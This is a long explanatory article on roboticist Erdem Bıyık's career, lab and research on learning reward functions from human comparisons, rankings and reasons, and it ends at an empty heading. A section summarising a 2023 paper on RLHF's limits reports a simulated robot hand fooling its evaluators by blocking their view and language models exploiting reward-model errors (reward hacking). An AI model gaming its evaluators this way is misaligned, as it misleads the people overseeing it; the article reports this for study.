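# Erdem Bıyık: career, research and views on learning from human feedback

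## From Bilkent University to a robotics lab at USC

Erdem Bıyık is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles, with a courtesy appointment in electrical and computer engineering. He leads the Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab, or Lira Lab, and studies how robots can learn what people want from small amounts of human feedback.

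Robot models that can attempt a variety of tasks still need many expert demonstrations to do any particular job well. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025), Bıyık calls this a costly and impractical barrier to using robots in the real world. The article presents algorithms that let people without expertise adjust a robot's behaviour by comparing, ranking or rating what it does, or by talking to it.

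### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, so it needs a measure of how well each attempt went. A reward function provides this by giving each behaviour a number, which is higher when the behaviour is better. For a robot arm that has to set a bowl on a plate, an engineer might award ten points if the bowl ends up on the plate and subtract one point for every second taken. A careful five-second run then scores 5. A two-second run that slams the bowl down scores 8, even if the bowl chips, because the engineer didn't include a penalty for damage. The engineer adds one, trains the arm again and finds another omission. MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* describes this cycle of revision as slow and hard to scale up, especially for tasks with many steps.

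Reward learning instead estimates the reward function from what a person does, says or chooses. The person might give a demonstration, for example by steering the arm through the task with a controller (teleoperation). The robot can copy the movements or infer which reward function would make them a sensible choice. Either way, the arm is awkward to control, so the recorded movements may fall short of what the person wanted. In a talk abstract for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), Bıyık describes learning from demonstrations as the most common approach but says it needs a great deal of data. He adds that demonstrations are unreliable in a surprising number of domains, including driving.

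A preference comparison asks less of the person. The arm makes two runs, one slow and gentle, the other fast and rough, and the person says which is better. Researchers call each recorded run a trajectory. To get from choices to numbers they usually assume that people choose the better trajectory more often as the gap in reward grows. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

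P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R is the person's reward function. If both runs have the same reward, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by one point it is 73%, and by three points 95%. The learning algorithm then looks for the reward function under which the answers it has received are most probable. The model leaves room for mistakes, and expects most of them where the two runs are nearly as good as each other. Its weakness is that one answer to an either-or question carries at most one bit of information, and Bıyık says in the same abstract that comparisons are "still data-hungry".

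Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. People compare pairs of trajectories, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their answers. The arm then practises until its policy, the rule or network by which it chooses actions, earns high scores from the reward model. Chatbot developers use the same procedure with pairs of written answers. The policy can only be as good as the scores it trains on. If people only ever compared runs on an empty table, the reward model's scores are unreliable when the table is full of glasses. Bıyık co-wrote a well-known 2023 paper on the limits of the method.

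### Education and early posts

Bıyık came to robotics from signal processing. He studied electrical and electronics engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara from 2012 to 2017 and spent a semester at the National University of Singapore in 2015. He graduated first of 170 students by grades, according to his 2024 CV.

From April 2016 to September 2017, Bıyık worked on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with Tolga Çukur at Turkey's National Magnetic Resonance Research Center. One project used compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than a scanner would normally take. Another looked for ways to suppress the dark bands that a fast type of scan tends to leave across the picture. He published three journal papers with Çukur between 2016 and 2020. Bıyık spent the summer of 2016 at EPFL in Lausanne with Rüdiger Urbanke, working on approximate message passing, a family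 of algorithms for estimating an unknown signal from noisy data. He also worked for the Turkish defence company Aselsan in 2015 and again in 2017, the second time partly on MRI. None of this work concerned human preferences, but learning those poses a similar problem of recovering something hidden from as few measurements as possible.

Bıyık moved into robotics at Stanford University, starting a doctorate in electrical engineering under Dorsa Sadigh in September 2017. Their first joint paper on learning reward functions from comparisons appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning in October 2018. Bıyık earned a master's degree in 2019 and finished the doctorate in June 2022 with a thesis on learning from human preferences, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

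In the summer of 2021 Bıyık was a research intern at Google under Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Craig Boutilier. He adapted his robot-learning algorithms to recommender systems there, according to a speaker biography in Sonoma State University's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Like a robot learning from people, a service that suggests films has to find out what someone likes without asking too many questions. A preprint from the project came out in 2023, and Bıyık, Chow and Boutilier co-authored another paper, on reinforcement learning, in 2024.

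From July 2022 to July 2023, Bıyık was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked there with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan on active reward learning, in which the learning system chooses which question to ask next. He also worked with Dragan on applying reinforcement learning to deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses to the brain through implanted electrodes. This project led to a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

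Bıyık joined USC in August 2023. That September, USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, introduced him as one of ten new computer science faculty members. In his first autumn there, he designed and taught a graduate course on robot learning. His courtesy appointment in electrical and computer engineering began in January 2024. He has since been an associate editor of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* and finance chair of the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning. Tang (2026), in *USC Advances Humanoid Robotics, Robot Learning and 3D Manipulation at RSS 2026*, reports that he is also an area chair of the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference.

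### The Lira Lab

The lab's aim is wider than learning from comparisons. USC LiraLab describes an approach in which a robot first models the behavior and goals of the people and machines around it, using both the information they provide on purpose and the information they "leak". The robot then uses that model to adapt to them while they interact. For instance, a person who grabs the arm to stop it from dropping a bowl leaks information about how they want bowls handled, without being asked.

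The lab's own site, USC's 2023 announcement and the AAAI biography give the lab's full name as the Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab. *Multi-fingered Robots Could Transform Shipboard Operations and Autonomous Maintenance*, a USC news release (Tang, 2026), instead calls it the Learning and Intelligent Robot Assistants Lab.

In late 2026 the group has 26 members besides Bıyık, by the count in USC LiraLab's *People*. Eleven are master's students and seven are undergraduates. Ruiqi Wang, who has a doctorate from Purdue University, is the postdoctoral fellow, and Fatemeh Bahrani is a visiting researcher. The six PhD students work on quite different things:

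- Yigit Korkmaz studies learning from many forms of feedback, from demonstrations and comparisons to gestures.
- Yutai Zhou works on reinforcement learning from preferences and on evaluating robot policies from recorded data.
- Pavel Czempin is interested in how robots can behave safely in situations unlike their training.
- Ayano Hiranaka studies people and AI agents that learn from each other.
- Bo-Ruei Huang works on robots that handle objects dexterously in everyday surroundings.
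- Yimin Tang works on path finding for many robots at once.

Four people have completed doctorates. The dates below come from USC LiraLab's *Publications*.

| Graduate | Dissertation | Co-adviser | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumedh Sontakke | *Foundation Models for Embodied AI* (May 2024) | Laurent Itti | Amazon Frontier AI and Robotics |
| Ayush Jain | *Decision Making in Complex Action Spaces* (December 2024) | Joseph Lim | Research scientist, Meta |
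| Jesse Zhang | *Scaling Robot Adaptation with Large Model Guidance* (June 2025) | Joseph Lim and Jesse Thomason | Postdoc, University of Washington |
| Anthony Liang | *Data-efficient Robot Learning using Natural Human Guidance* (June 2026) | Stephen Tu | Research scientist, Toyota Research Institute |

All four PhD graduates so far had a second adviser, and Sontakke finished only nine months after Bıyık arrived, so the list is limited evidence of the lab's own training. Six of the eight former master's students went on to PhD programmes, two of them at USC.

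### Collaborators

Sadigh is by far Bıyık's most frequent co-author, with more than two dozen joint papers between 2018 and 2024. In their research on preferences, the two worked with Nima Anari on choosing a whole batch of comparisons at once, with Dylan Losey on combining demonstrations with comparisons, and with Mykel Kochenderfer on reward functions too irregular for a simple formula. They also worked with Nils Wilde and Stephen Smith on answers given on a scale, which let a person say how much better one trajectory is than another. A group that included the two of them, Aaron Ames and Yisong Yue applied preference learning to exoskeletons to find out which way of walking the wearer prefers.

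Bıyık also studied traffic at Stanford. Between 2018 and 2021, he, Sadigh, Ramtin Pedarsani and Daniel Lazar published a series of papers on roads that human drivers share with autonomous cars. They studied how routing the autonomous cars and influencing people's choice of route could reduce congestion.

Russell and Dragan kept writing papers with Bıyık after his year at Berkeley, mainly on robots that learn from spoken or written comparisons, such as a request to do the same thing more slowly. Much of his collaboration at USC is through students he advises jointly with colleagues. Thomason has worked with the lab on learning from where people look and how they move their hands. Tu has worked with it on large reward models and on learning from demonstrations that lack a record of the robot's actions. Daniel Seita's joint papers include one on asking people for the reasons behind their preferences.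 Lim's are mostly about reinforcement learning, and Sven Koenig's about path finding.

### Awards

Some of the honours in Bıyık's biographies are personal, and others belong to papers with several authors. After the student prizes, the earliest personal honour is selection as one of the HRI Pioneers of 2022. This workshop for early-career researchers, held at the main conference on human-robot interaction (HRI), is more a selective doctoral forum than a prize for a finding. HRI Pioneers' *Past Workshops and Proceedings* puts that year's cohort at 14 students and postdocs.

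AAAI chose Bıyık for the New Faculty Highlights at its 2025 conference, a series of 30-minute invited talks in which new faculty members survey their research. The series had 40 speakers from around the world, according to the University of Minnesota's *Aryan Deshwal’s Work Featured at AAAI Conference*. In 2026, the Office of Naval Research selected Bıyık as one of 23 Young Investigators from nearly 330 applicants, according to its *2026 Young Investigators* (2026). That September, the lab received an Amazon Research Award for a project on robots and people handling objects together.

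The honourable mention at HRI 2020, one of two in the Technical Advances category, went to *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020), a paper by six authors with Minae Kwon first and Bıyık second. It extended the usual models of rational people so that a robot can anticipate the suboptimal choices people make when risk is involved. Kwon and colleagues found that the more accurate model made collaboration between people and robots safer and more efficient.

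At the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, a paper by Jain, Lim, Bıyık and three others won the Outstanding Paper Award on Empirical Reinforcement Learning Research. The conference gives such awards to a few papers each year across several categories, according to University of Würzburg's *CAIDAS-Beitrag erhält Auszeichnung als herausragender Beitrag auf der RLC 2026* (2026). Jain is the first author and Bıyık the fifth of six. The paper is about reinforcement learning itself and does not involve human feedback. Many algorithms train one network to estimate the long-run reward of each action and a second network, the actor, to find the action with the highest estimate. The actor improves its choice in small steps, so it can get stuck on an action that beats similar ones but is not the best overall. Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients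 in Complex Q-functions*, designed an actor that makes several proposals and takes the best. In tests on robot hands, restricted walking and recommender systems, it found the optimal action more often than other designs did.

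## Learning what people want by asking them to compare

Bıyık's research at Stanford and Berkeley starts from the observation that people often find it easier to pick the better of two robot behaviours than to steer the robot through a good one. A robot should therefore show people alternatives and ask which they prefer. It should also choose its questions carefully, because people don't want to answer thousands of them.

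In his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of working out a reward function from demonstrations. The method relies on near-optimal demonstrations, and Bıyık writes that people rarely provide them, partly because of cognitive limits. He proposes using comparisons "instead of (or in addition to)" demonstrations.

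### What goes wrong with demonstrations

Even a skilled demonstrator may behave in ways that a robot shouldn't copy. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 study by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, who suggested that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that imitated its owner perfectly would drive too aggressively for them.

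In the award-winning 2020 study of risk, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and coming up to a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for being late. The researchers varied the chance of the light turning red (5% or 95%), how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide. Most people stopped in every version, which was the better choice at 95% but the worse one on average at 5%.

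Kwon and colleagues then compared two models of these drivers. In the "noisily rational" model, people make random mistakes but are always most likely to choose the option with the highest expected reward. In cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, people can exaggerate small probabilities and give losses more weight than gains. On a measure of prediction error where lower is better, prospect theory scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The advantage came from the 5% case, since the two models did about equally well at 95%.

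In a second task, people and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who took the online version preferred the stable tower. Ten others worked with a real Fetch robot and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot's model accounted for this caution, the robot got in their way less and they finished sooner.

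The two towers differ by only one point in expected value, so choosing the stable one is not a serious mistake. In the driving survey, people chose the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart. Bıyık's remark about unreliable driving demonstrations, in the AAAI talk abstract *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, is based on this study. The evidence is indirect, because the people in the survey chose between two answers and never drove. The study does show that people's choices under risk don't always follow expected reward, which also complicates learning from comparisons.

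### Choosing the next question

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, set out a method for picking comparisons. It works in a loop:

1. The designer describes each trajectory by a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of them, R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ), where ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) its features and ω the weights. The robot has to learn only ω.
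2. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. With no other knowledge, it treats them all as equally likely.
3. It shows a question Q and receives an answer q. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that answer under each possible ω.
4. Bayes' rule updates the distribution: P(ω | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) P(ω). Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it.
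5. The robot searches for the question with the highest information gain and returns to step 3.

Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about ω. An equivalent formula shows which questions score well:

information gain = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is an average over the possible weights. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. This remaining uncertainty is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but the robot can't predict the answer to.

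Suppose the person teaching the arm to set a bowl on a plate is equally likely to care mainly about the bowl or mainly about speed. Question 1 compares a slow, gentle run (answer A) with a fast, rough one (answer B). A person who cares about the bowl picks A with probability 0.9, and a person who cares about speed picks it with probability 0.1. Question 2 shows the same run twice, so both kinds of person pick at random.

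| | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: slow against fast | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.5 |
| Question 2: identical runs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |

If the person answers A to Question 1, the probability that they care mainly about the bowl rises from 50% to 90%. Any answer to Question 2 would leave it at 50%.

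The last column shows volume removal, an earlier method that Sadigh, Dragan and two co-authors published in 2017. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then adds up the weight lost. After answer A to Question 1, one hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the other from 0.5 to 0.05, a total loss of 0.5. In Question 2 both fall from 0.5 to 0.25, again a total loss of 0.5, but the robot learns nothing because the two hypotheses are still equally likely.

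Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest volume removal score. They argue that the older method worked in practice because its search tended to settle on another question before reaching one with identical options. It could still choose nearly identical options. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second was better.

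Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum gain for each question, for example to account for the person's time, and the robot stops once no remaining question is expected to reach its minimum. After one answer to Question 1, asking another question like it would gain only 0.211 bits on average. If the minimum were 0.3 bits for every question, the robot would ask once and stop.

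Finding the best possible sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot plans only one question ahead. The 2019 paper includes a proof that this shortcut comes close to the best sequence. In the 2020 paper, however, Bıyık and colleagues write that information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks a mathematical property needed when each question depends on earlier answers. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments.

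### Tests on simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulations: an abstract control problem, a car on a road with another vehicle, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm reaching past obstacles. They generated 100 random sets of weights and used simulated people to answer questions from a pool of 500,000. They measured learning by alignment, which reaches 1 when the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain in all four simulations. It was still faster when people could also answer "about equal", although that option helped volume removal by making it less likely to select questions that compared identical runs.

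The simulated people answered according to the same choice model that the learning algorithm assumed, which made the simulations an easier test than the user studies. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve worked with a real Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question.

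People rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also saw fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, although the difference was statistically significant only in driving and tossing. After those two tasks, they watched one trajectory based on each method's learned weights and on average preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this last test for the Fetch robot because computing the trajectories would have taken too long.

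In 2025, Bıyık wrote that the method was ten times as data-efficient as the alternatives of its time, such as volume removal, and cited the 2019 paper. The paper's experiments support faster learning, but its text does not give that figure. It calls the improvement significant and plots alignment against the number of questions, so any ratio depends on the level of alignment at which one compares the curves.

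### Getting more out of each answer

Even a well-chosen comparison gives at most one bit of information. In the thesis, Bıyık contrasts this with demonstrations, which record what the person does at every time step. Palan and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone "very inefficient" in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to get a rough idea of what the person wants, then refines it with comparisons.

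Bıyık and colleagues developed DemPref further in 2020. The robot uses demonstrations to form a prior, then refines it by asking questions. The researchers proved that, when questions are chosen for information gain, this order yields at least as much information as asking questions first, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with the Fetch arm. In the Fetch task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which the researchers attributed to their lower quality.

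Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person trained it once with inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They said the DemPref robot did the task better and that they would rather use DemPref again, both by statistically significant margins. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block.

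This is good evidence for adding comparisons, but it doesn't show that they work better than demonstrations in general. People steered the arm from a keyboard, and many found it hard. The researchers expected inverse reinforcement learning to do better with more carefully designed features and more varied training. DemPref also needed a demonstration, and people didn't find it significantly easier to use.

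Other work gets more information from each answer. The thesis explains geometrically why answers on a scale help. From a plain choice, the robot learns which side of a boundary the weights lie on, while an intermediate answer places them on a particular surface.

The exoskeleton study combined comparisons with ratings. It involved three people, one of whom had never worn the device. The algorithm learned how each person's preferences varied with four settings of the walking pattern, and avoided patterns it predicted would be uncomfortable. The study shows that the approach is usable when every trial takes physical effort, but three people are too few to show much about how well it would work for others.

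In 2024, Evan Ellis, Gaurav Ghosal, Russell, Dragan and Bıyık reconsidered what a robot should try to learn from its questions. A question scores well on information gain if it reduces uncertainty about the weights, even if the answer makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose a gentle landing for the bowl matters twice as much as speed under one hypothesis and three times as much under another. The arm might move identically under both, so a question that separates them would waste the person's time. According to Bıyık, the group's generalized acquisition function, a formula for scoring possible questions, lets designers set other objectives. A designer could then ignore differences in the weights that don't affect behaviour.

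### The time it takes to choose

Choosing questions well also takes computing time. In the DemPref study, people waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained. Those questions came from volume removal, but information gain takes a similar amount of computation.

Bıyık and Sadigh's first paper on comparisons, in 2018, had already proposed choosing several questions at once. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) extended the idea. The robot updates its estimate only after each batch, and several people with similar preferences can answer at the same time. But the robot can't use the answers from a batch to choose other questions in that batch, so it may need more questions overall.

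The ten questions with the highest individual scores tend to be near-copies of one another, so they make a poor batch. Checking every possible batch is impractical because there are more than 20 quadrillion ways to choose 10 questions from 200. The group's preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool that gives higher scores to sets of informative but dissimilar items. If two questions each have an information score of 1, the pair scores 1 − s², where s is their similarity. A pair with similarity 0.9 therefore scores 0.19, while a pair with similarity 0.1 scores 0.99. The algorithm builds the batch one question at a time, each time adding the one that raises the total score most.

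Bıyık and colleagues tested this method on five simulated tasks, using 100 random reward functions and simulated people who never made mistakes. It learned fastest of the six batch methods in every task except landing a spacecraft, where a simpler one was fastest. Choosing questions in batches took about three seconds per question, while choosing them one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds in four of the tasks and was too slow to run in the fifth.

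The time comparison isn't quite like for like, because the batch methods picked from a ready-made list of 500,000 questions while the one-at-a-time method designed each question from scratch. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this could look biased, but argue that the one-at-a-time method would be slow even with a list, because it has to score the questions and update its estimate after every answer.

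These batch methods are part of APReL, an open-source Python library that Bıyık, Aditi Talati and Sadigh released in 2022. It lets researchers try different kinds of feedback, choice models and ways of scoring questions without writing each one from scratch.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of this depends on a model of how people choose, and Bıyık and colleagues list its accuracy as a limitation of their approach. The robot uses the model to interpret answers and to judge which questions are easy, so an error in it affects both.

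The risk study shows one way it can fail. The noisily rational model that did badly there is the Bradley–Terry model applied to expected rewards. Comparing recorded runs avoids part of the problem, because the person sees what happened instead of betting on it. Kwon and colleagues accept the simpler model when rewards are certain. Information gain also favours clearly different options, and people's choices in the driving survey were most reliable when the expected rewards were far apart. But a person who watches the arm slam down a bowl without chipping it may still worry about the next bowl, and that risk would then affect their answer.

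The weighted sum of features can be wrong too. In one experiment from the thesis, people taught a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score. A weighted sum always favours shots near the corners of the area the robot can reach, even if the person's favourite target is in the middle. Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can represent a peak anywhere. After 15 questions, it predicted people's choices significantly better than the weighted sum, and people rated the robot's play higher.

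Preferences can also change during a task. A driver who is happy to let one car in may become impatient and block the next. A standard learning algorithm treats both this kind of change and disagreement between people as noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore designed questions in which each comparison continues from the trajectory the person just chose, so that the robot can learn how one experience affects the next choice.

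A person may also misjudge what they see. In the batch research, ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car, and about 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving. One of the ten preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. Another mistook some collisions for near misses and considered them acceptable to keep up speed. The algorithm's estimates of these two people's preferences were less certain than its estimates for the others, but it could not detect that one of them had misread the scene.

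## The limits of human feedback

A robot that chooses its questions well still depends on people's answers, which are sometimes wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys this kind of failure and many others in RLHF.

Bıyık is one of the paper's 32 authors. Its contributions note lists Stephen Casper and Xander Davies as the central writers and Bıyık as one of five advisers, who also include Dragan and Sadigh. The paper is therefore better evidence of the views he was willing to put his name to than of his own arguments. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted it in December 2023 and made it a finalist for its outstanding paper award a year later, according to LIRA Lab's *News*.

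### The 2023 criticisms

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about language models. They describe 23 problems and group most of them by the stage of RLHF at which they arise:

- Feedback: In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object, because they couldn't tell the difference.
- Reward model: A language model trained to score highly on a reward model often ends up producing nonsense, unless developers penalize it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Exploiting errors in the reward model like this is called reward hacking.
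- Policy: OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4 worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its answers matched their accuracy less closely.

The paper classes 13 problems as tractable, because better methods could address them within RLHF. The robot hand is an example, since developers could show people everything the robot observes. The other ten are fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require something other than RLHF. Reward hacking is one of these, because no reward model is perfect. Another is that people can't reliably judge difficult work. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

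The paper calls this distinction "soft". A fundamental problem also isn't necessarily specific to RLHF. For example, Casper and colleagues argue that reward models will always make some mistakes in new situations because no finite set of examples covers every case. This limitation applies to machine learning in general, so replacing RLHF wouldn't necessarily help.

Casper and colleagues mainly recommend combining several safety measures that fail in different ways. Besides using RLHF, they say, developers should train models against inputs designed to make them misbehave, have outsiders test them, and study how the models reach their decisions. They also want companies to tell the public or auditors how they chose the people who gave feedback, how they handled disagreement, and what their tests found. They acknowledge that other methods share many of RLHF's problems, so those methods may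 fail in the same cases.

The paper describes RLHF as it was in 2023. Researchers have since made progress on several of the problems, and Bıyık has worked on four of them.

### People who want different things

Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's feedback, and it combines qualities such as honesty, tone and length into a single score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that the score also reflects the culture of the people who gave the feedback and even the interface they used.

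Annotators often disagree. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat disagreement as random error, so they follow the majority. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in the data they examined didn't fit that assumption. The sources included unclear tasks and different tastes in style.

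Bıyık had worked on this problem before the 2023 paper. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), Myers, Bıyık and colleagues consider a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top is for cooked meals, and the bottom has space but is for toys. People can reasonably disagree about where the banana should go.

Pairwise comparisons alone may not reveal such a disagreement. Suppose half of a household prefers the top shelf, then the middle, then the bottom, and the other half prefers the reverse. If the robot doesn't know who is answering, every comparison of two shelves splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared. Rankings of all three shelves distinguish the two cases, because the divided household gives only two of the six possible orders, while an indifferent household gives all six equally often.

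Myers and colleagues therefore asked people for rankings and modelled them as a mixture:

P(ranking) = α₁ P(ranking | R₁) + … + α_M P(ranking | R_M),

where M is the number of groups, R₁ to R_M are their reward functions and α₁ to α_M are their shares of the answers. If people behave as the model assumes, enough rankings of K trajectories will identify the groups as long as M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight are enough for six.

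The researchers tested the method online with 24 people who ranked simulated spacecraft landings and 26 who ranked videos of the banana robot. In the landing task, people had instructions either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the algorithm had no data on which instruction they had. Choosing questions by information gain took about 35% fewer rankings than choosing at random to reach the same accuracy in the landing task, and about 10% fewer in the banana task.

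The designer has to tell the algorithm how many groups there are, although trying several numbers may help. The method also doesn't determine which group the robot should obey. Casper and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve such a conflict and compare the problem to the one democracies face when they combine people's preferences without satisfying everyone.

### Predicting what each annotator thinks

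Another approach is to predict each person's judgment separately. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024), which Bıyık co-wrote, applies this approach to offensive text. In its data, five people rated each sentence from 0 (least toxic) to 4 (most toxic), and each person rated 20 sentences. The data also included the raters' demographics and their answers to a survey about matters such as the websites they used.

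The most accurate of three methods used a language model to turn the sentence and the information about the annotator into a list of numbers, from which a smaller network predicted the rating. With the sentence alone, its predictions were off by 0.75 points on average. Adding the person's demographics, past ratings and survey answers reduced the error to 0.61, which matched the best earlier result on this data. Giving the same information to a chatbot-style model in a prompt also helped, but its error never fell below 0.69. The third method, a technique from recommender systems that learns a profile of each annotator during training, barely improved on its baseline.

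Jaggi and colleagues suggest that demographics add little to what survey answers already reveal. Their results support this for three of the four language models they tested, where removing demographics raised the error by only 0.01. For the most accurate model, removing them raised the error from 0.61 to 0.69, and using demographics guessed from people's other answers gave an error of 0.66. Guessing demographics this way creates a privacy problem, because answers to harmless-looking survey questions can reveal a person's race or gender. The data also covers only English text from the United States and Canada.

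### Annotators with different expertise

Annotators sometimes disagree because one knows more than another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that a person may also be reliable on one part of a task and unreliable on another. A cook might be a good judge of how a robot cuts vegetables but a poor judge of whether its grip will damage the motor.

Bıyık and Rachel Freedman wrote *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* with four co-authors. USC LiraLab lists it as a workshop paper from June 2025. The workshop, *Continual Robot Learning from Humans* at RSS 2025, invited papers of two to six pages and allowed researchers to publish the work elsewhere later.

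*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), which Bıyık did not co-author, went further by letting the learning system choose whom to ask as well as when. Freedman and colleagues found that this worked better than the methods they compared it with in tests on recommending papers and on COVID-19 vaccine testing. Researchers have thus started to ease the problem of unequal expertise, which is consistent with the 2023 paper's labelling of choosing good annotators as "tractable".

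### Asking for reasons

A reward model can predict people's choices correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a person always prefers a run in which a robot arm picks up a large red cube to one in which it picks up a small blue cube. Size and colour explain these choices equally well. If the person cares about size but the model has learned to reward red, it will predict the wrong choice when the large cube is blue and the small one is red.

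*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes learning correlations instead of causes as a common failure of RLHF. In his 2025 article, Bıyık writes that it is often useful to know why a person preferred an option. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, designed a way to use those reasons. Bıyık and Seita supervised the work equally. The method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

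1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. A language model does the same for the task description, giving θ, and for the person's reason, such as "the cube is larger", giving ψ.
2. The algorithm splits φ into a matching part, which points in the same direction as ψ, and a leftover part at right angles to it. The matching part is (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ.
3. The reward is φ · θ, so it splits in the same way into a matching reward and a leftover reward.
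4. During training, the matching reward has to predict which trajectory the person chose. The algorithm penalizes any difference in leftover reward between the two trajectories.

In the cube example, the model has to fit the choice using size, without colour as a shortcut. A looser version allows some difference in leftover reward, which suits cases where people have many different reasons for their choices.

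Hwang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with a large and a small cube. The large cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model chose correctly in the picking task when it learned from images.

| Training | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 83% | 17% |
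| Comparisons from four tasks | 87% | 53% |
| Four tasks, with a simpler use of reasons | 87% | 81% |
| Four tasks, with ReCouPLe | 98% | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 17% means the model had mostly learned to follow colour. ReCouPLe almost eliminated the problem. But its advantage was much smaller when the models received a numerical description of the scene instead of images. With swapped colours, it then averaged 88% over the four tasks, against 86% for comparisons alone.

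People may not have to explain every choice. In the numerical version of the picking task, ReCouPLe scored 82% when every comparison came with a reason and 78% when only a quarter did. A model trained on comparisons from that task alone scored 54%. In a separate set of tasks, ReCouPLe scored 66% on a task it hadn't trained on, compared with 55% for a model trained on comparisons alone.

The results are promising, but a computer generated all the preferences and reasons. People may not know why they chose something, or may mention only one of several reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons could be unreliable or costly to collect, and that the method still needs tests on real robots.

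### What better questions can and can't fix

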